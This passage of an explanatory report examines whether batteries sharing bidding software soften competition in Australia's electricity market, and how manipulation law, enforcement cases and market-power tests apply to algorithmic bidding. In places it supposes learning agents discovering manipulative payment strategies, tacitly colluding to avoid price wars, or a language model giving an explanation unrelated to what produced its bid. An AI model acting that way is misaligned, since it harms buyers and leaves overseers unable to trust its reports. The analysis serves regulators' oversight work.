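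Eschenbaum repeated this for every five-minute step of the day, using the previous 90 days to estimate how prices move and updating the estimates each week. Between 3 and 10 pm, the typical value fell, as expected, from $151 when both the battery and the region's fleet were low on energy to $38 when both were well charged.

Eschenbaum next took capacity that a battery had offered just above the market price and moved 10%, 25% or 50% of it down to a price the operator would accept. An open-source copy of AEMO's dispatch program then cleared the auction again with everyone else's bids unchanged. With the original bids, the copy's price was typically within 5 cents of the published price, and within $20 in 97% of intervals.

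The second clearing shows how much more the battery would have sold and how far the price would have fallen. Eschenbaum used these figures to calculate the owner's gain, after subtracting the value of the energy used, and the loss to other owners whose batteries use the same software.

Suppose an additional sale from a battery would have earned its owner $20 an hour and lowered the price by $0.10 per MWh. Rivals on the same software were selling 400 MW, so they would have lost $40 an hour. An owner interested only in its own profit would have made the sale. If the battery held back to protect the rivals, its bid must have given their profits a weight of at least 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. With 800 MW of rival output, a weight of 0.25 would be enough. This weight, called the conduct parameter, is 0 if a battery's bids maximize only its owner's profit and 1 if they give the rivals' profits the same weight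 as the owner's.

Real bids contain mistakes, so no single weight explains every missed sale. For each possible weight, Eschenbaum squared the gain left unexplained and averaged the results. The estimate is the weight with the lowest average. In the example, a weight of 0 leaves $20 unexplained, which gives 400 when squared. A weight of 0.25 leaves $10, which gives 100, and any weight of 0.5 or more gives zero.

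### What the test found

Eschenbaum applied the test to 12 batteries that use Autobidder and seven that use Mosaic, in auctions between 4 and 10 pm. The sample contains 15,882 cases, each covering one battery in one auction, and Eschenbaum tried about three changes in each. The table sorts the cases by the provider's share of near-margin battery capacity, which is the capacity that batteries offered within one price band of the market price. The improvement in fit is the percentage by which the estimated weight lowers the score, compared with a weight of 0.

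| Provider's share of near-margin battery capacity | Tesla: weight | Tesla: improvement in fit | Fluence: weight | Fluence: improvement in fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| 30–40% | 1.00 | 25.2% | 0.74 | 6.5% |
| 40–50% | 1.00 | 27.8% | 1.00 | 18.0% |
| 50–60% | 1.00 | 13.8% | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| 60–70% | 1.00 | 20.1% | 1.00 | 10.6% |
| 70–80% | 0.31 | 9.2% | 0.00 | under 0.1% |

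When a software provider handles between 30% and 70% of the battery capacity near the market price, the batteries bid as if their owners gave rivals on the same software a weight of 1. The estimated weight is also 1 below 30%, but there it explains almost nothing about the bids. Above 70%, too few cases involve more than one owner to support much of a conclusion. The 30% to 70% range corresponds, on average, to about 20% to 60% of a region's installed battery capacity. Both figures exclude gas and hydro plants, so a provider with half the battery capacity near the market price may control a much smaller share of all the supply near that price.

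The improvement in fit is better evidence than the weight of 1, which would mean that these batteries bid as one company. Eschenbaum tried only changes that add cheap supply, which almost always cost rivals money. A higher weight therefore rarely fits worse than a lower one, just as 0.5 and 1 fit equally well in the example. To show that a weight was too high, the test would also need changes that withhold more energy.

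Eschenbaum's own check illustrates the problem. When he randomly shuffled the rivals' losses among Tesla's cases, the estimated weight was still 1 in more than half of the trials. However, the shuffled losses seldom improved the fit by more than 5%, while the real ones improved it by 14% to 28%. For Fluence, shuffling usually brought the weight below 0.5, so its estimates are more informative than Tesla's.

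Even the largest improvement leaves 72% of the score unexplained, and the smallest in this range leaves more than 93%. So most of the missed profit, as measured by the test, has some other cause, such as forecasting errors, owners' settings or errors in the estimated value of energy.

The test found no sign in the reserve markets that rivals sharing software stop competing, but it could hardly have found one. Across all 2,804 changes that Eschenbaum tried there, rivals on the same software would have lost less than $5 in total, compared with $559,000 in the energy market. The result is therefore not evidence that batteries compete harder for reserves than for energy.

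### What it costs buyers

To estimate the cost, Eschenbaum took the change that would have earned the owner the most and multiplied the resulting fall in price by the region's demand. The price would have fallen by $1.28 per megawatt-hour in the typical case and by $2.70 on average. In a region that uses 6,000 MW, a fall of $2.70 saves buyers $1,350 in five minutes. Scaled up to all the evening auctions that met the test's conditions, the savings come to A$5.5 million a year, of which A$3.1 million comes from Tesla's customers and A$2.4 million from Fluence's.

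A$5.5 million is a small sum for this market. It equals about six days of revenue for the NEM's 58 large batteries, which earned about A$28.8 million in a single month (Heynes, 2026, *Australia's NEM BESS fleet earns AU$29 million in August*). The software error at Synergy's battery in Western Australia cost buyers more than that over eight months.

Eschenbaum considers the estimate conservative because it changes one battery's bid at a time, while batteries that acted together would hold back more. The fleet is also growing quickly, so the same conduct would affect more auctions in future.

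The sample also leaves out six days of extreme prices, because a few enormous missed profits would have dominated the squared scores. The AER attributed much of that quarter's high average price to three of those days (11, 12 and 26 June 2025). Withholding is worth most on such days, so the true cost could be much higher. But Fluence says traders took more control on several high-priced days that month. If so, the software may have mattered less on those days.

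Other choices push the estimate up. A battery that sells more at six o'clock lowers the price then but has less to sell at seven, which raises the price at that hour. Eschenbaum counted only the fall at six. Where several batteries could have lowered the price in the same auction, the estimate uses the largest fall. Rivals might also have responded to the cheaper offer by raising their own. The A$5.5 million is therefore a rough guide to scale, not a lower limit.

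### Could something else explain the missed sales?

Hindsight could explain the results, because a sale that looks profitable afterwards may have looked unwise when the owner had to decide. In that case, the results should be strongest for bids submitted long before the auction, but Eschenbaum found they were strongest for the latest bids. For bids submitted in the last 15 minutes, the improvement in fit was 19.8% for Tesla and 11.2% for Fluence. For bids from 15 minutes to an hour ahead, it was 2.6% and 4.9%, and for earlier bids it was zero. Few of Tesla's bids were that early, but the pattern is hard to explain by hindsight.

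Owners may also have costs that outsiders cannot see, such as battery wear or warranty limits. For Fluence, a hidden cost of between $8 and $28 per megawatt-hour, depending on the provider's share, would explain the missed sales just as well as concern for rivals does. Eschenbaum considers most of these figures too high, because a finer calculation never changed the estimated value of energy by more than $11. But that $11 measures the calculation's precision and is little guide to what a warranty or contract might cost an owner, so hidden costs remain a plausible explanation for the sales Fluence's customers missed.

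They explain Tesla's less well. The necessary cost was $16 per megawatt-hour in one group and $59 in another, and no cost was high enough in the other two. In those two groups, some changes would have benefited the owner without any extra energy sales, so a cost on each megawatt-hour sold could not offset the gain. It is not obvious how an owner profits from asking a lower price without selling more, and some of these cases may reflect errors in the estimates.

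A more serious alternative explanation is that owners hold back their batteries to keep prices high for their other plants. Eschenbaum counted an owner's gains and losses only on its batteries in the region, leaving out coal, gas and hydro plants and hedge contracts. Stanwell, for example, which the study lists as a probable Autobidder customer, also runs large coal plants in Queensland. It could lose more from a lower price than it would gain from an extra battery sale. This motive would fit the AER's finding that New South Wales batteries in larger portfolios held back more in tight conditions.

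Eschenbaum addressed this with placebo groups. If an owner simply wants a high price, assuming that it cares about any similar group of batteries should explain its bids as well as assuming that it cares about batteries on the same software. For each provider, Eschenbaum drew 500 groups of batteries that had different owners and different software but similar capacity, and that bid close to the market price in the same auctions. None of these groups improved the fit as much as the batteries that shared software.

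| Provider | Improvement with rivals on the same software | Average improvement with placebo groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 19.6% | 13.2% |
| Fluence | 9.7% | 2.1% |

This is the best evidence that shared software matters. But for Tesla, about two-thirds of the improvement also appears with batteries that have no connection to Autobidder. A general interest in high prices could explain that part, leaving a much smaller effect specific to the software.

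Even this smaller effect could have an innocent explanation, because batteries on the same software tend to make similar offers. Suppose two Tesla customers ask $131 and $132 and a battery on other software asks $140. If the first owner cuts its price, it is more likely to take a sale from the second than from the third. Rivals on the same software would lose more than the placebo group, even though each owner chose its price independently. Matching the groups by capacity does not remove this difference in how close their offers are.

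Ownership may also be less separate than the test assumes. The study lists CleanCo and Stanwell as probable Autobidder customers in Queensland, and the state government owns both. In Victoria, it names Eku Energy as a party to two batteries that use Mosaic, Hazelwood with Engie and Rangebank with Shell. A company with a stake in both batteries would have a reason to limit competition between them even if they didn't share software. In the auctions where the test found an effect, a provider's near-margin capacity belonged to 2.2 companies on average, so one or two such connections could affect the result. Queensland and Victoria accounted for 73% of those cases.

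Finally, Eschenbaum tested whether the method finds joint interests where they certainly exist, by estimating how much weight owners give to their own other batteries. For Tesla's customers, the estimated weight was 1, as it should be, and the fit improved by 12.4%. The weight means little by itself, for the reason given above, but the better fit shows that the method can detect a real joint interest. Fluence's customers seldom have two batteries in the same region, so the test is uninformative for them.

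### How software could come to protect rivals

The study infers conduct from bids and has no evidence of what happens inside the software. A developer could have written a program to maximise its customers' combined profit, but the motive looks weak. Eschenbaum identified sampled cases where an owner's most profitable change to its bid would have cost rivals on the same software more than the owner gained. By not making the change, the owner gave up about $40 on average in the five-minute auction, and the rivals kept about $77. Across these cases, over the ten months of data, owners gave up A$29,000 and rivals kept A$54,000. The totals for the full market would be larger, but not obviously large enough to justify the legal risk. Most of what buyers overpay goes to other generators, which supply most of the electricity.

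Tesla denies that Autobidder can coordinate with others on its own. Before the study appeared, Declan Kelly made a broader case in *Bidding algorithms*, a post on the Substack blog Currently Speaking. Kelly argued that owners set their own limits and strategies, that their aims differ, and that a battery that breaks from the group can earn more. Kelly also thought that providers have little reason to build software that colludes, because collusion is illegal and would bring customers marginal gains at best. Eschenbaum's figures support the point about small gains, but they also weaken the argument about breaking away, because an owner is unlikely to notice a missed $40, especially if the software revises the bid a few minutes before the auction.

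The effect could also arise by accident, even if nobody told the software to protect rivals and the programs never punished one another. Suppose ten batteries on the same software each sell 50 MW more at the same moment, and the price falls by $5. A program that compares only one battery's sales with the price might estimate that 50 MW lowers the price by $5, when the true effect is about $0.50. Each battery would then limit its sales roughly as if one company owned all ten.

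Mosaic's settings include an assumption about how prices respond to sales, but no public evidence shows that Mosaic or Autobidder makes this error. The error would grow gradually with a provider's share, whereas the improvement in fit appears abruptly at about 30%. Eschenbaum treats that jump as a real threshold but does not identify what in the software would cause it. The providers' code and the data they use to estimate price effects could settle the question, but neither is public.

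### Rental housing and petrol

Eschenbaum adapted the conduct test from Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic pricing in multifamily rentals* (2026), a study of American landlords who use common software to set rents. The study found that the software made rents respond more closely to market conditions, and that rents fitted a model in which landlords consider the profits of others using the same software as well as their own. Calder-Wang and Kim had to estimate how tenants choose between buildings, while Eschenbaum could recalculate prices from the auction's rules.

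Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They used abrupt changes in how stations set prices to identify those that had probably adopted pricing software. After adoption, margins rose at stations with local competitors, but where only two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted. The researchers could compare the same stations before and after adoption. Eschenbaum could not do this for batteries without knowing when owners started using their software or switched providers.

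## Enforcement cases and the law on market power and bidding software

Investigators can obtain evidence that economists cannot, such as recorded phone calls, internal presentations and the code of a bidding program. They have mostly used it to show that a seller deceived somebody, and have had much less success against sellers that openly asked a high price.

### The American ban on manipulation

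Joskow and Kahn could not tell from public data whether the California generating units that stood idle in summer 2000 were broken. In Reliant's case, part of the answer came from recorded phone calls in which its traders discussed shutting plants for two days in June to push up the price. Reliant paid $13.8 million in 2003 to settle with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates American wholesale electricity markets, and $22.2 million in 2007 to end a criminal case.

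Enron, an energy trading company, relied more on false schedules than on withholding. In one scheme, its traders scheduled power in a circle and collected payments for relieving congestion they had not relieved. Three traders pleaded guilty to federal charges. Because these cases ended in settlements and guilty pleas, no court had to decide how high a seller may bid.

Congress responded in 2005 by giving FERC broad power to punish manipulation. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) lists three elements of a breach: a fraudulent scheme, a false statement or the omission of something the seller has a duty to disclose; intent or recklessness; and a connection with a sale of electricity that FERC regulates.

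A high bid alone lacks the first element because it deceives nobody. If firm A in the earlier example offers 100 MW at $500 when its cost is $40, it is exercising market power, but the operator knows what price A is asking. If A instead falsely reports the same 100 MW as out of service, the market price is the same, but A has made a false statement. FERC deals with openly high bids mainly in advance. It decides which companies may sell at market prices and approves price caps and mitigation, in which the operator replaces a seller's bid with an estimate of its cost.

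### JPMorgan's cheap-looking bids

In 2013 the bank JPMorgan paid $410 million over bids that looked cheap. It had rented old gas plants in southern California that the grid operator seldom used because they usually cost more to run than the market price. JPMorgan made them profitable by collecting top-up payments. When California's grid operator schedules a plant and the market price turns out lower than the plant's bid, the operator pays the difference so that the plant does not lose money by running.

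JPMorgan began in September 2010 with two units at Huntington Beach. At one of them, it asked about $90 per megawatt-hour for the first 91 megawatt-hours, the least the unit could reliably produce in an hour. The rules capped this price at twice the unit's estimated cost, and JPMorgan asked for the maximum, although the day-ahead price averaged only $30 to $35. But it also offered to pay the operator $30 for every further megawatt-hour it took. If the operator's software scheduled 100 of those, the average cost of all 191 would be about $27 per megawatt-hour, which looked cheaper than the day-ahead price.

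The next day, JPMorgan asked slightly more than the real-time price for the extra energy, so the operator often cut the unit back to its minimum output. The bank could then collect the full $90 as a top-up and, under the formula, also keep market revenue for the same energy. On 22 September 2010, one unit earned $71,962 in the market and spent $106,567 on gas and other running costs. A top-up of $159,987 turned the loss into a profit of $125,382.

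FERC's investigators examined 12 bidding strategies in California and the Midwest. In one, JPMorgan bid −$30 for the last hours of a day and then $999 for the first two hours of the next. The plants could not stop instantly, so the operator paid $999 for the energy they produced while slowing down, when the market price was about $12.

The investigators also had evidence beyond the bids. A presentation for a senior executive credited the "new asset optimization strategy" with capturing the top-ups, and a spreadsheet projected profits of $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018 if the strategy kept working. When California's market monitor asked JPMorgan's staff to explain the bids, they did not mention the top-ups. The bank also started 10 of the 12 strategies after the investigation began.

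JPMorgan admitted these facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. It paid a $285 million penalty and gave up $125 million in profits. California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) reports that market monitoring detected the bids. FERC also approved all five of the operators' urgent requests to change their rules.

Because the case settled, no court decided whether bids that follow the market's rules can amount to fraud. FERC maintains that they can, since nobody can list every possible scheme in advance. It also found that JPMorgan had tested its bids and studied the operators' responses until it could usually predict the payments. A learning agent rewarded for total revenue could find the same strategy by trial and error, without anyone having to set it out in a presentation.

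### Stored water in Spain

Spanish authorities tried to penalise Iberdrola for charging too much for stored hydroelectric energy, but lost after more than a decade. According to CNMC (2015), Spain's competition and energy regulator, the company raised the offer prices of its hydroelectric plants on the Duero, Sil and Tajo rivers between 30 November and 23 December 2013. The regulator treated this as manipulation and fined Iberdrola €25 million.

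Iberdrola replied that it was saving water during a drought. The regulator's findings also led to a criminal case against the company and four executives, which ended in acquittal in January 2024. Crónica Económica, a Spanish news site, quotes the judge's finding that Iberdrola had put all its available hydroelectric energy on the market. Atalayar's *Spanish court acquits Iberdrola and four executives of inflating electricity prices* reports that generators could also set their own prices for hydroelectric power at the time.

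The finding that Iberdrola offered all its energy rebuts a charge of physical withholding, but not one of economic withholding through high prices. According to Indigo's *DLA Piper advises Iberdrola on CNMC fine annulment*, the judge also addressed economic withholding, accepting that the company could take future water supplies and weather forecasts into account. This is the opportunity cost argument, and a battery owner could make the same argument based on a price forecast.

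Nobody appealed against the acquittal. Celorio (2026), in *La Justicia da la razón a Iberdrola y levanta la sanción*, reported in July 2026 that the National Court had then annulled the fine. A criminal court had already examined the facts and rejected the charge, so the National Court applied the rule against punishing someone twice for the same conduct. The regulator might have kept its fine if nobody had prosecuted, because a criminal case requires stronger proof.

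The regulator did better against owners of gas plants. It found that Naturgy had priced its plants out of the day-ahead auction, knowing that the grid operator would still have to call on some of them in a separate market for relieving grid constraints. The regulator estimated that Naturgy gained at least €13 million. Crónica Económica reports that the National Court upheld a €5.8 million fine on Endesa for the same conduct and that Endesa appealed to the Supreme Court. An outsider can estimate the cost of gas, whereas the cost of Iberdrola's water was not observable in this way, and the constraints market gave the gas plants' owners an obvious reason to miss the day-ahead auction.

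Prosecutors also failed with a criminal case they brought in 2024 over prices at another Naturgy plant. The National Court closed it the following April, according to The Corner's *National Court dismisses proceedings brought by Public Prosecutor’s Office against Naturgy Generación*.

### Britain and Germany

In 2020, InterGen agreed to pay £37 million to settle a case brought by Ofgem, the British energy regulator. On four days in 2016, InterGen had given the grid operator misleading information about whether its gas plants would run in the evening peak, and the operator paid high prices to secure their output. As in the American cases, the regulator could identify a false signal that the company had sent.

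Ofgem can also act against a generator for charging excessive prices without showing that it misled anyone. A condition in British generators' licences forbids them to gain excessively when full power lines force the grid operator to change their output. SSE paid £9.78 million in 2023 because it had charged too much to reduce output at its Foyers pumped-storage station at such times.

Two inquiries into German electricity producers ended without a finding that they had illegally withheld capacity. The European Commission suspected E.ON of withholding capacity to raise German prices. In 2008, E.ON agreed to sell about 5,000 MW of power stations and its transmission network, and the Commission closed the case without finding a breach. Germany's competition authority then collected hourly data on about 340 generating units for 2007 and 2008. It reported in 2011 that the largest producers had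 the means and the incentive to withhold capacity, but it did not find enough evidence to bring a case.

### REMIT and algorithmic traders

Since 2011, the EU's REMIT regulation has banned orders and trades that send misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level, and withholding can fall under that ban. National regulators investigate and impose fines, while ACER analyses trading data and alerts them to suspicious behaviour. Under the 2024 revision, ACER can also run cross-border investigations, which it planned to begin in the second half of 2026, according to its *REMIT Quarterly*.

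ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) describes Spanish cases in which three companies, Neuro Energia, Gesternova and Axpo Iberia, used bots to send large numbers of orders to the continuous intraday market in 2022 and early 2023. Most of the orders were allegedly not genuine and did not meet the exchange's requirements. The exchange's computers had to process them all, which slowed the formation of the queue. The companies' genuine sell orders could then be first in line for the best buyers when extra transmission capacity to France became available.

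Spain's regulator penalised all three in 2024, and ACER describes the decisions as open to appeal. The exchange had already changed its rules in March 2023 to rank queued orders by price instead of arrival time, which removed the advantage. The alleged scheme depended on speed and false orders, so these cases are weak evidence of how regulators would treat a program that simply learned to bid high.

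Since May 2024, Article 5a of the revised REMIT has required companies that trade by algorithm to test and monitor their systems, set trading limits, prevent erroneous orders and plan for failures. They must also have controls to ensure that the systems comply with REMIT (Better Regulation, *Article 5a Algorithmic trading*, 2024). These requirements still apply when a company buys its program from a software provider.

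Companies that use algorithms must notify the authorities and keep records for five years. The national regulator may demand a description of their strategies, trading parameters and controls, so it can examine a bidding program before it suspects a particular trade.

By early 2026, only 671 of the 21,169 companies in the EU register had declared algorithmic trading. ACER considers that low, though many registered companies rarely trade. Even if all 671 were among the 2,812 companies active on organised marketplaces in the first quarter, under 24% of active companies had declared it. By contrast, automated systems executed 70% of the volume on EPEX, one of Europe's largest power exchanges, in 2024, up from 44% in 2020. A few large traders could account for much of that volume, so the gap between the two shares suggests that some declarations are missing but does not show how many.

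From 29 October 2027, companies will have to report which algorithm placed an order or concluded a trade. Until then, ACER cannot routinely link an order to the program behind it. ACER (2026) counted 453 potential breaches of all kinds under review at mid-year. Fines across the EU totalled little more than €1.2 million in the 12 months to March 2026, which is small compared with JPMorgan's.

### Rebidding in Australia

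Australian generators can rebid until shortly before each auction, so the law there largely concerns whether they rebid honestly. The regulator sued Stanwell, a generator owned by the state of Queensland, over rebids on two days in February 2008. The rules then required generators to make offers in good faith, and the regulator argued that Stanwell had not. The Federal Court dismissed the case in 2011 because the regulator had not proved its allegations.

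The AEMC's rewritten rule has banned false or misleading offers since July 2016. A seller breaches the ban by making an offer it does not genuinely intend to honour. Suppose firm A offers 100 MW at $40 all afternoon but plans to raise the price to $15,000 just before the auction, whatever happens to demand. The $40 offer is misleading because it leads rivals to expect cheap supply, and the late change leaves them little time to respond.

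A seller that changes its mind is in a much stronger legal position. AEMC staff explain that generators may rebid based on what they personally expect, even if the expectation is neither likely nor reasonable. The staff think this makes algorithmic collusion hard to punish. Internal records can contradict a seller's stated reason for rebidding, though the bids alone rarely can. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission in response to the AER’s consultation paper* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it argues that there is no way to distinguish a legitimate reason for rebidding from a wish to increase profit.

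In 2021, electricity customers brought a class action against Stanwell and CS Energy, Queensland's other large state-owned generator, alleging that the companies had used rebids to create artificial shortages and price spikes. The claim relies on competition law's ban on misusing market power, so the customers must prove that the generators had substantial market power and misused it, but not that any offer was false. Proving this is difficult when market power comes and goes with the weather and with congestion on power lines.

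In August 2026, the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) published its bulletin on automated bidding and third-party services. It expects plant owners to vet a software provider before signing a contract, adapt the software to their own plant, and check regularly that its bids comply with the rules. They also need a plan for when the service fails. If the software breaks a rule, the owner is still responsible, and the provider may also be liable if it was "directly or indirectly concerned" in the breach.

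The bulletin also covers rivals that share a provider. The AER expects the provider to bid for each owner independently, based on that owner's plant, portfolio and commercial aims. A program that maximised the joint profit of several owners would clearly fail this test. How the test applies is less clear if a program gives every owner the same price forecast and then calculates each bid separately. Such a program would pass if independence means only that each owner has its own objective.

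Owners may use automatic logs as the record of why they rebid if the logs capture the inputs, decision logic and outputs of each decision. This works well for a program with fixed rules, which can record that the forecast fell below $200 and triggered a rebid. A neural network's inputs and bids are easy to record, but its decision logic may be thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret.

The regulator's bulletin is not binding. A court would apply the existing rules and could disagree with the regulator's reading of them. K&L Gates' *Electricity Market Participants on Notice* (2026) notes that the bulletin creates no new obligations, although a government-commissioned review chaired by Tim Nelson had flagged automated bidding as a key risk.

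### When there is no agreement

Competition law punishes rivals that agree on prices. In Australia, a cartel requires a contract, arrangement or understanding between competitors. Since 2017 the law has also prohibited concerted practices, a looser form of cooperation, if they are meant or likely to lessen competition substantially. But a company that watches its rivals and independently decides not to undercut them has not cooperated with them in the legal sense, even if they reason the same way.

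Chan (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion and Australian competition law*, warned that algorithmic collusion could become a problem in Australia's National Electricity Market (NEM). If two bidding programs separately learn that price cuts lead to price wars and keep their prices high, their owners may never have communicated or even known what the programs had learned. Buyers would pay as much as under a cartel, but there would be no understanding between the owners for a court to find.

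Legislators have a reason to leave that gap open. A company can obey an order not to telephone its rivals, but if it is ordered to ignore how they will respond, it can't be sure what price it may charge. This objection is weaker in electricity than in other markets, because regulators can estimate the running cost of a gas plant and use it as a standard. The objection still largely applies to batteries, because a battery's cost is itself a forecast.

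Competition law is easier to apply to rivals that use the same software, because each has at least a contract with the provider. If they know that the provider coordinates their prices and accept it, a court can find an agreement among them. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in a 2016 case about Eturas, a booking system that many Lithuanian travel agents shared. Its administrator had sent the agents a message about capping discounts. The court held that agents who knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless they distanced themselves from it.

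Competitors do not break antitrust law merely by buying the same program. In 2025 the federal appeals court for the western United States rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. The hotels had not agreed with one another to use it, they did not have to follow its recommendations, and the claim did not allege that the software pooled their confidential data. Two battery owners who each choose Autobidder or Mosaic would have a similar defence.

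A contract with a third party can break the law if it gives a company an interest in its rival's profits. In 2006 KeySpan, which owned power stations in New York City, signed a financial contract with Morgan Stanley that paid it more when the price of capacity was high. Morgan Stanley made an offsetting contract with KeySpan's largest rival, so KeySpan in effect earned money on the rival's sales as well as its own, which gave it good reason to keep its bids high. The US Department of Justice treated this as an unlawful agreement, and KeySpan paid $12 million and Morgan Stanley $4.8 million in settlements.

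Eschenbaum's conduct test looks for the same incentive in software. Australian law could apply to such software even if the owners had no understanding with each other, because the ban on contracts that substantially lessen competition also covers a contract between an owner and its software provider. But whoever brought the case would have to prove that the contract had this effect. Eschenbaum's estimate of A$5.5 million a year, with several other possible explanations for the missed sales, would be weak evidence.

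### California's law on common pricing algorithms

California addressed shared pricing software in AB 325, a 2025 law that took effect in January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more persons, that draws on competitors' data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it forbids coercing another person to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

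Bidding software could fit the definition because several owners use the same product and a bid is a price. A program trained on rivals' published bids would use competitors' data, and the definition is not limited to confidential data. A program that used only market prices and weather forecasts would be a harder case, although market prices result from rivals' bids.

The two bans are narrower than the definition. One still requires a conspiracy, so it does not cover programs that each learn on their own to keep prices high. The other requires coercion, and an owner who lets a program submit bids automatically but can override it has probably not been coerced. The provider in Harrington and Ortner's model comes closer to coercion, because it refuses to serve any firm that ignores its recommended price.

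Federal law is probably the larger obstacle. After the California crisis, a public utility from Washington state sued power companies under California's antitrust law. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 2004 because they would have required a court to decide what wholesale prices should have been, which is FERC's responsibility. In 2015 the US Supreme Court allowed state antitrust claims over manipulation in natural gas markets, so a state case about electricity bids could still succeed. But AB 325 is more likely to affect software that sets retail prices than software that bids in California's wholesale auctions.

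### Intent when no trader wrote the bid

How much an authority must prove about a seller's state of mind depends on the rule.

| Rule | What an authority must show about the seller's state of mind |
|---|---|
| US ban on manipulation | Intent or recklessness |
| REMIT ban on manipulation | Nothing if the orders sent misleading signals; intent if the seller only attempted manipulation |
| Australian ban on false or misleading offers | Usually that the seller did not genuinely intend to honour the offer |
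| Australian rule that a plant must be able to deliver what it offers | Nothing |
| British licence condition on excessive gains when lines are full | Nothing |

Rules that don't require proof of intent are the easiest to apply to software. The owner of the Hornsdale battery paid a A$900,000 penalty in 2022 for offering, and being paid for, reserves that the battery could not provide. Western Australia's regulator fined Synergy even though it accepted that a software error had caused the overpricing.

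Where intent matters, an investigator has to examine the people involved with the program. The owner's instructions are the most direct evidence. An owner would struggle to explain away a setting that makes the program maximise the profit of several rival owners, or a rule that raises offers for cheap capacity to the price cap five minutes before every auction. Test results can also matter if the owner saw warning signs in them before the program entered the market.

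The best evidence in a case about a learning agent may be what its owner did after seeing the results. Suppose an agent had discovered JPMorgan's first strategy by itself. On the first day, the bank could have said truthfully that it had not planned the result. But the operator's daily reports would soon have shown staff that the plants were losing money in the market and relying on top-up payments. If staff had understood this and left the agent running, particularly after the market monitor asked questions, FERC could have argued that they intended the payments or were reckless about them.

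High prices give an owner much less warning than payments like those. An owner whose battery earns more than expected may see only that the program works well, and has no duty to ask whether it has learned to avoid price wars. A language model might write an explanation of its bid, but the explanation may not describe what produced the bid.

The software provider may know more than any owner, because it sees the bids and results of all its customers. Yet Australian courts generally hold someone liable for helping to break a rule only if they knew the essential facts of the breach. A provider that never checked how its program affected rival owners could therefore be legally safer than one that checked, found a problem and did nothing.

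## The tests market monitors use and where learning agents strain them

Most high bids never lead to an investigation. Market monitors, which watch bids and prices for market power and manipulation, deal with them in two ways. In California and most other US markets, the operator checks for weak competition before each auction clears and lowers the bids of sellers that could exploit it. Regulators in Europe and Australia mostly let the auction clear and examine sellers' conduct afterwards.

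Checking bids beforehand can spare buyers the high price. The operator does not need to know why a seller bid high, so it treats a trader and a learning agent the same way. But it has to estimate each seller's cost in advance. A regulator that reviews bids afterwards can take account of breakdowns, forecasts and contracts, but only after buyers have paid.

### Pivotal suppliers

Both approaches use the residual supply index, which is the supply available from all sellers but one, divided by demand. The four sellers in the earlier example have 1,200 MW between them. Without firm A, 800 MW remain for 950 MW of demand, so A's index is 0.84. An index below 1 means the seller is pivotal. Firm B and the wind farm are also pivotal, at 0.95, but firm C is not, at 1.05.

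The index measures what a seller could do but does not account for its motive. Firm A scores 0.84 whether it has hedged nothing or 350 MW, although with the hedge it would lose money by withholding. The index can also miss market power. If demand were 890 MW, B's index would be 1.01, but B could still raise its offer from $60 to $149 and sell 190 MW, because only C would have spare capacity, and it asks $150.

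### How California lowers bids

California's operator, CAISO, applies a stricter version of the test to congested power lines. *Analysis on BAA Market Power Mitigation* (Lehman and Zhao, 2025) describes the procedure. The operator first clears a trial auction with the bids as submitted and notes which lines are full. For each full line, it excludes the three companies that could affect the line most, then compares the remaining supply that could relieve the line with the amount needed. If that supply falls short, the operator treats the line as uncompetitive.

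The operator then checks the bids of plants that could relieve that line. According to CAISO (2019), it lowers an excessive bid to an estimate of the plant's cost or to the competitive price in the wider market, whichever is higher. It uses the lowered bids when it clears the real auction.

The city uses 300 MW but can import only 200 MW, so it needs 100 MW from local suppliers. Suppose five local companies can supply 60, 50, 40, 40 and 30 MW. Without the largest three, 70 MW remain to meet that need, so the index is 0.7. If a local battery with an estimated cost of $88 bids $300 while the price outside the city is $65, the operator lowers the bid to $88.

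This procedure would not stop firm A from withholding in a market without congestion. CAISO assumes that its own area, which covers most of California, is competitive as a whole. Lehman and Zhao calculated how often the area would have failed if CAISO had tested that assumption in every fifteen-minute interval in the second half of 2024. It would have failed in 16% of intervals in July and 0.6% in December, mostly in the evening, when solar output drops and other plants have to increase production quickly. The calculation ignored imports, so it probably overstates the failure rate. CalCCA, an association of local public electricity suppliers, wants CAISO to include its own area in the test.

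An auction can fail the test without sellers having raised the price. The *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (Kurlinski, 2026) reported that real-time auctions across the wider western market failed the three-company test more often in 2025 than in 2024, yet the estimated markup in the real-time market stayed below $3 per megawatt-hour every month. In the day-ahead market, pivotal suppliers were less common than in any of the previous three years, partly because of new batteries, but the markup rose to $4.66.

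### Estimating what a battery's energy is worth

Batteries in California have been subject to mitigation since November 2021. The procedure exempts batteries of 5 MW or less if their parent company is not a net seller. It also exempts hybrid plants of any size, which typically combine a battery with solar panels and submit a single bid.

For most of the other batteries, CAISO uses this formula:

estimated cost = 1.1 × the larger of (*E* ÷ *η* + *w*) and *O*.

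*E* is the average price in the cheapest continuous block of hours long enough to charge the battery, *η* is the share of energy that remains after storage, and *w* is wear. *O* is the opportunity cost. For a four-hour battery, *O* is the day's fourth-highest hourly price, because a battery that can sell in the four highest-priced hours would lose revenue by selling for less.

Suppose a four-hour battery charges at $17 per megawatt-hour, keeps 85% of the energy and has a wear cost of $10. Replacing the energy and covering wear costs $17 ÷ 0.85 + $10, or $30. If the fourth-highest price is $80, the opportunity cost exceeds that $30, so the estimate is 1.1 × $80, or $88. The operator takes these prices from the day-ahead auction and uses the same estimate in real time for the whole day.

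CAISO may also lower a battery's bid to charge. A battery that bids a high price for energy inside a congested area adds to demand there, which can raise the price as effectively as withholding supply. The rules do not cover the reverse tactic, in which an owner could bid so little for energy that its battery stays empty, then profit through its other plants when supply later runs short.

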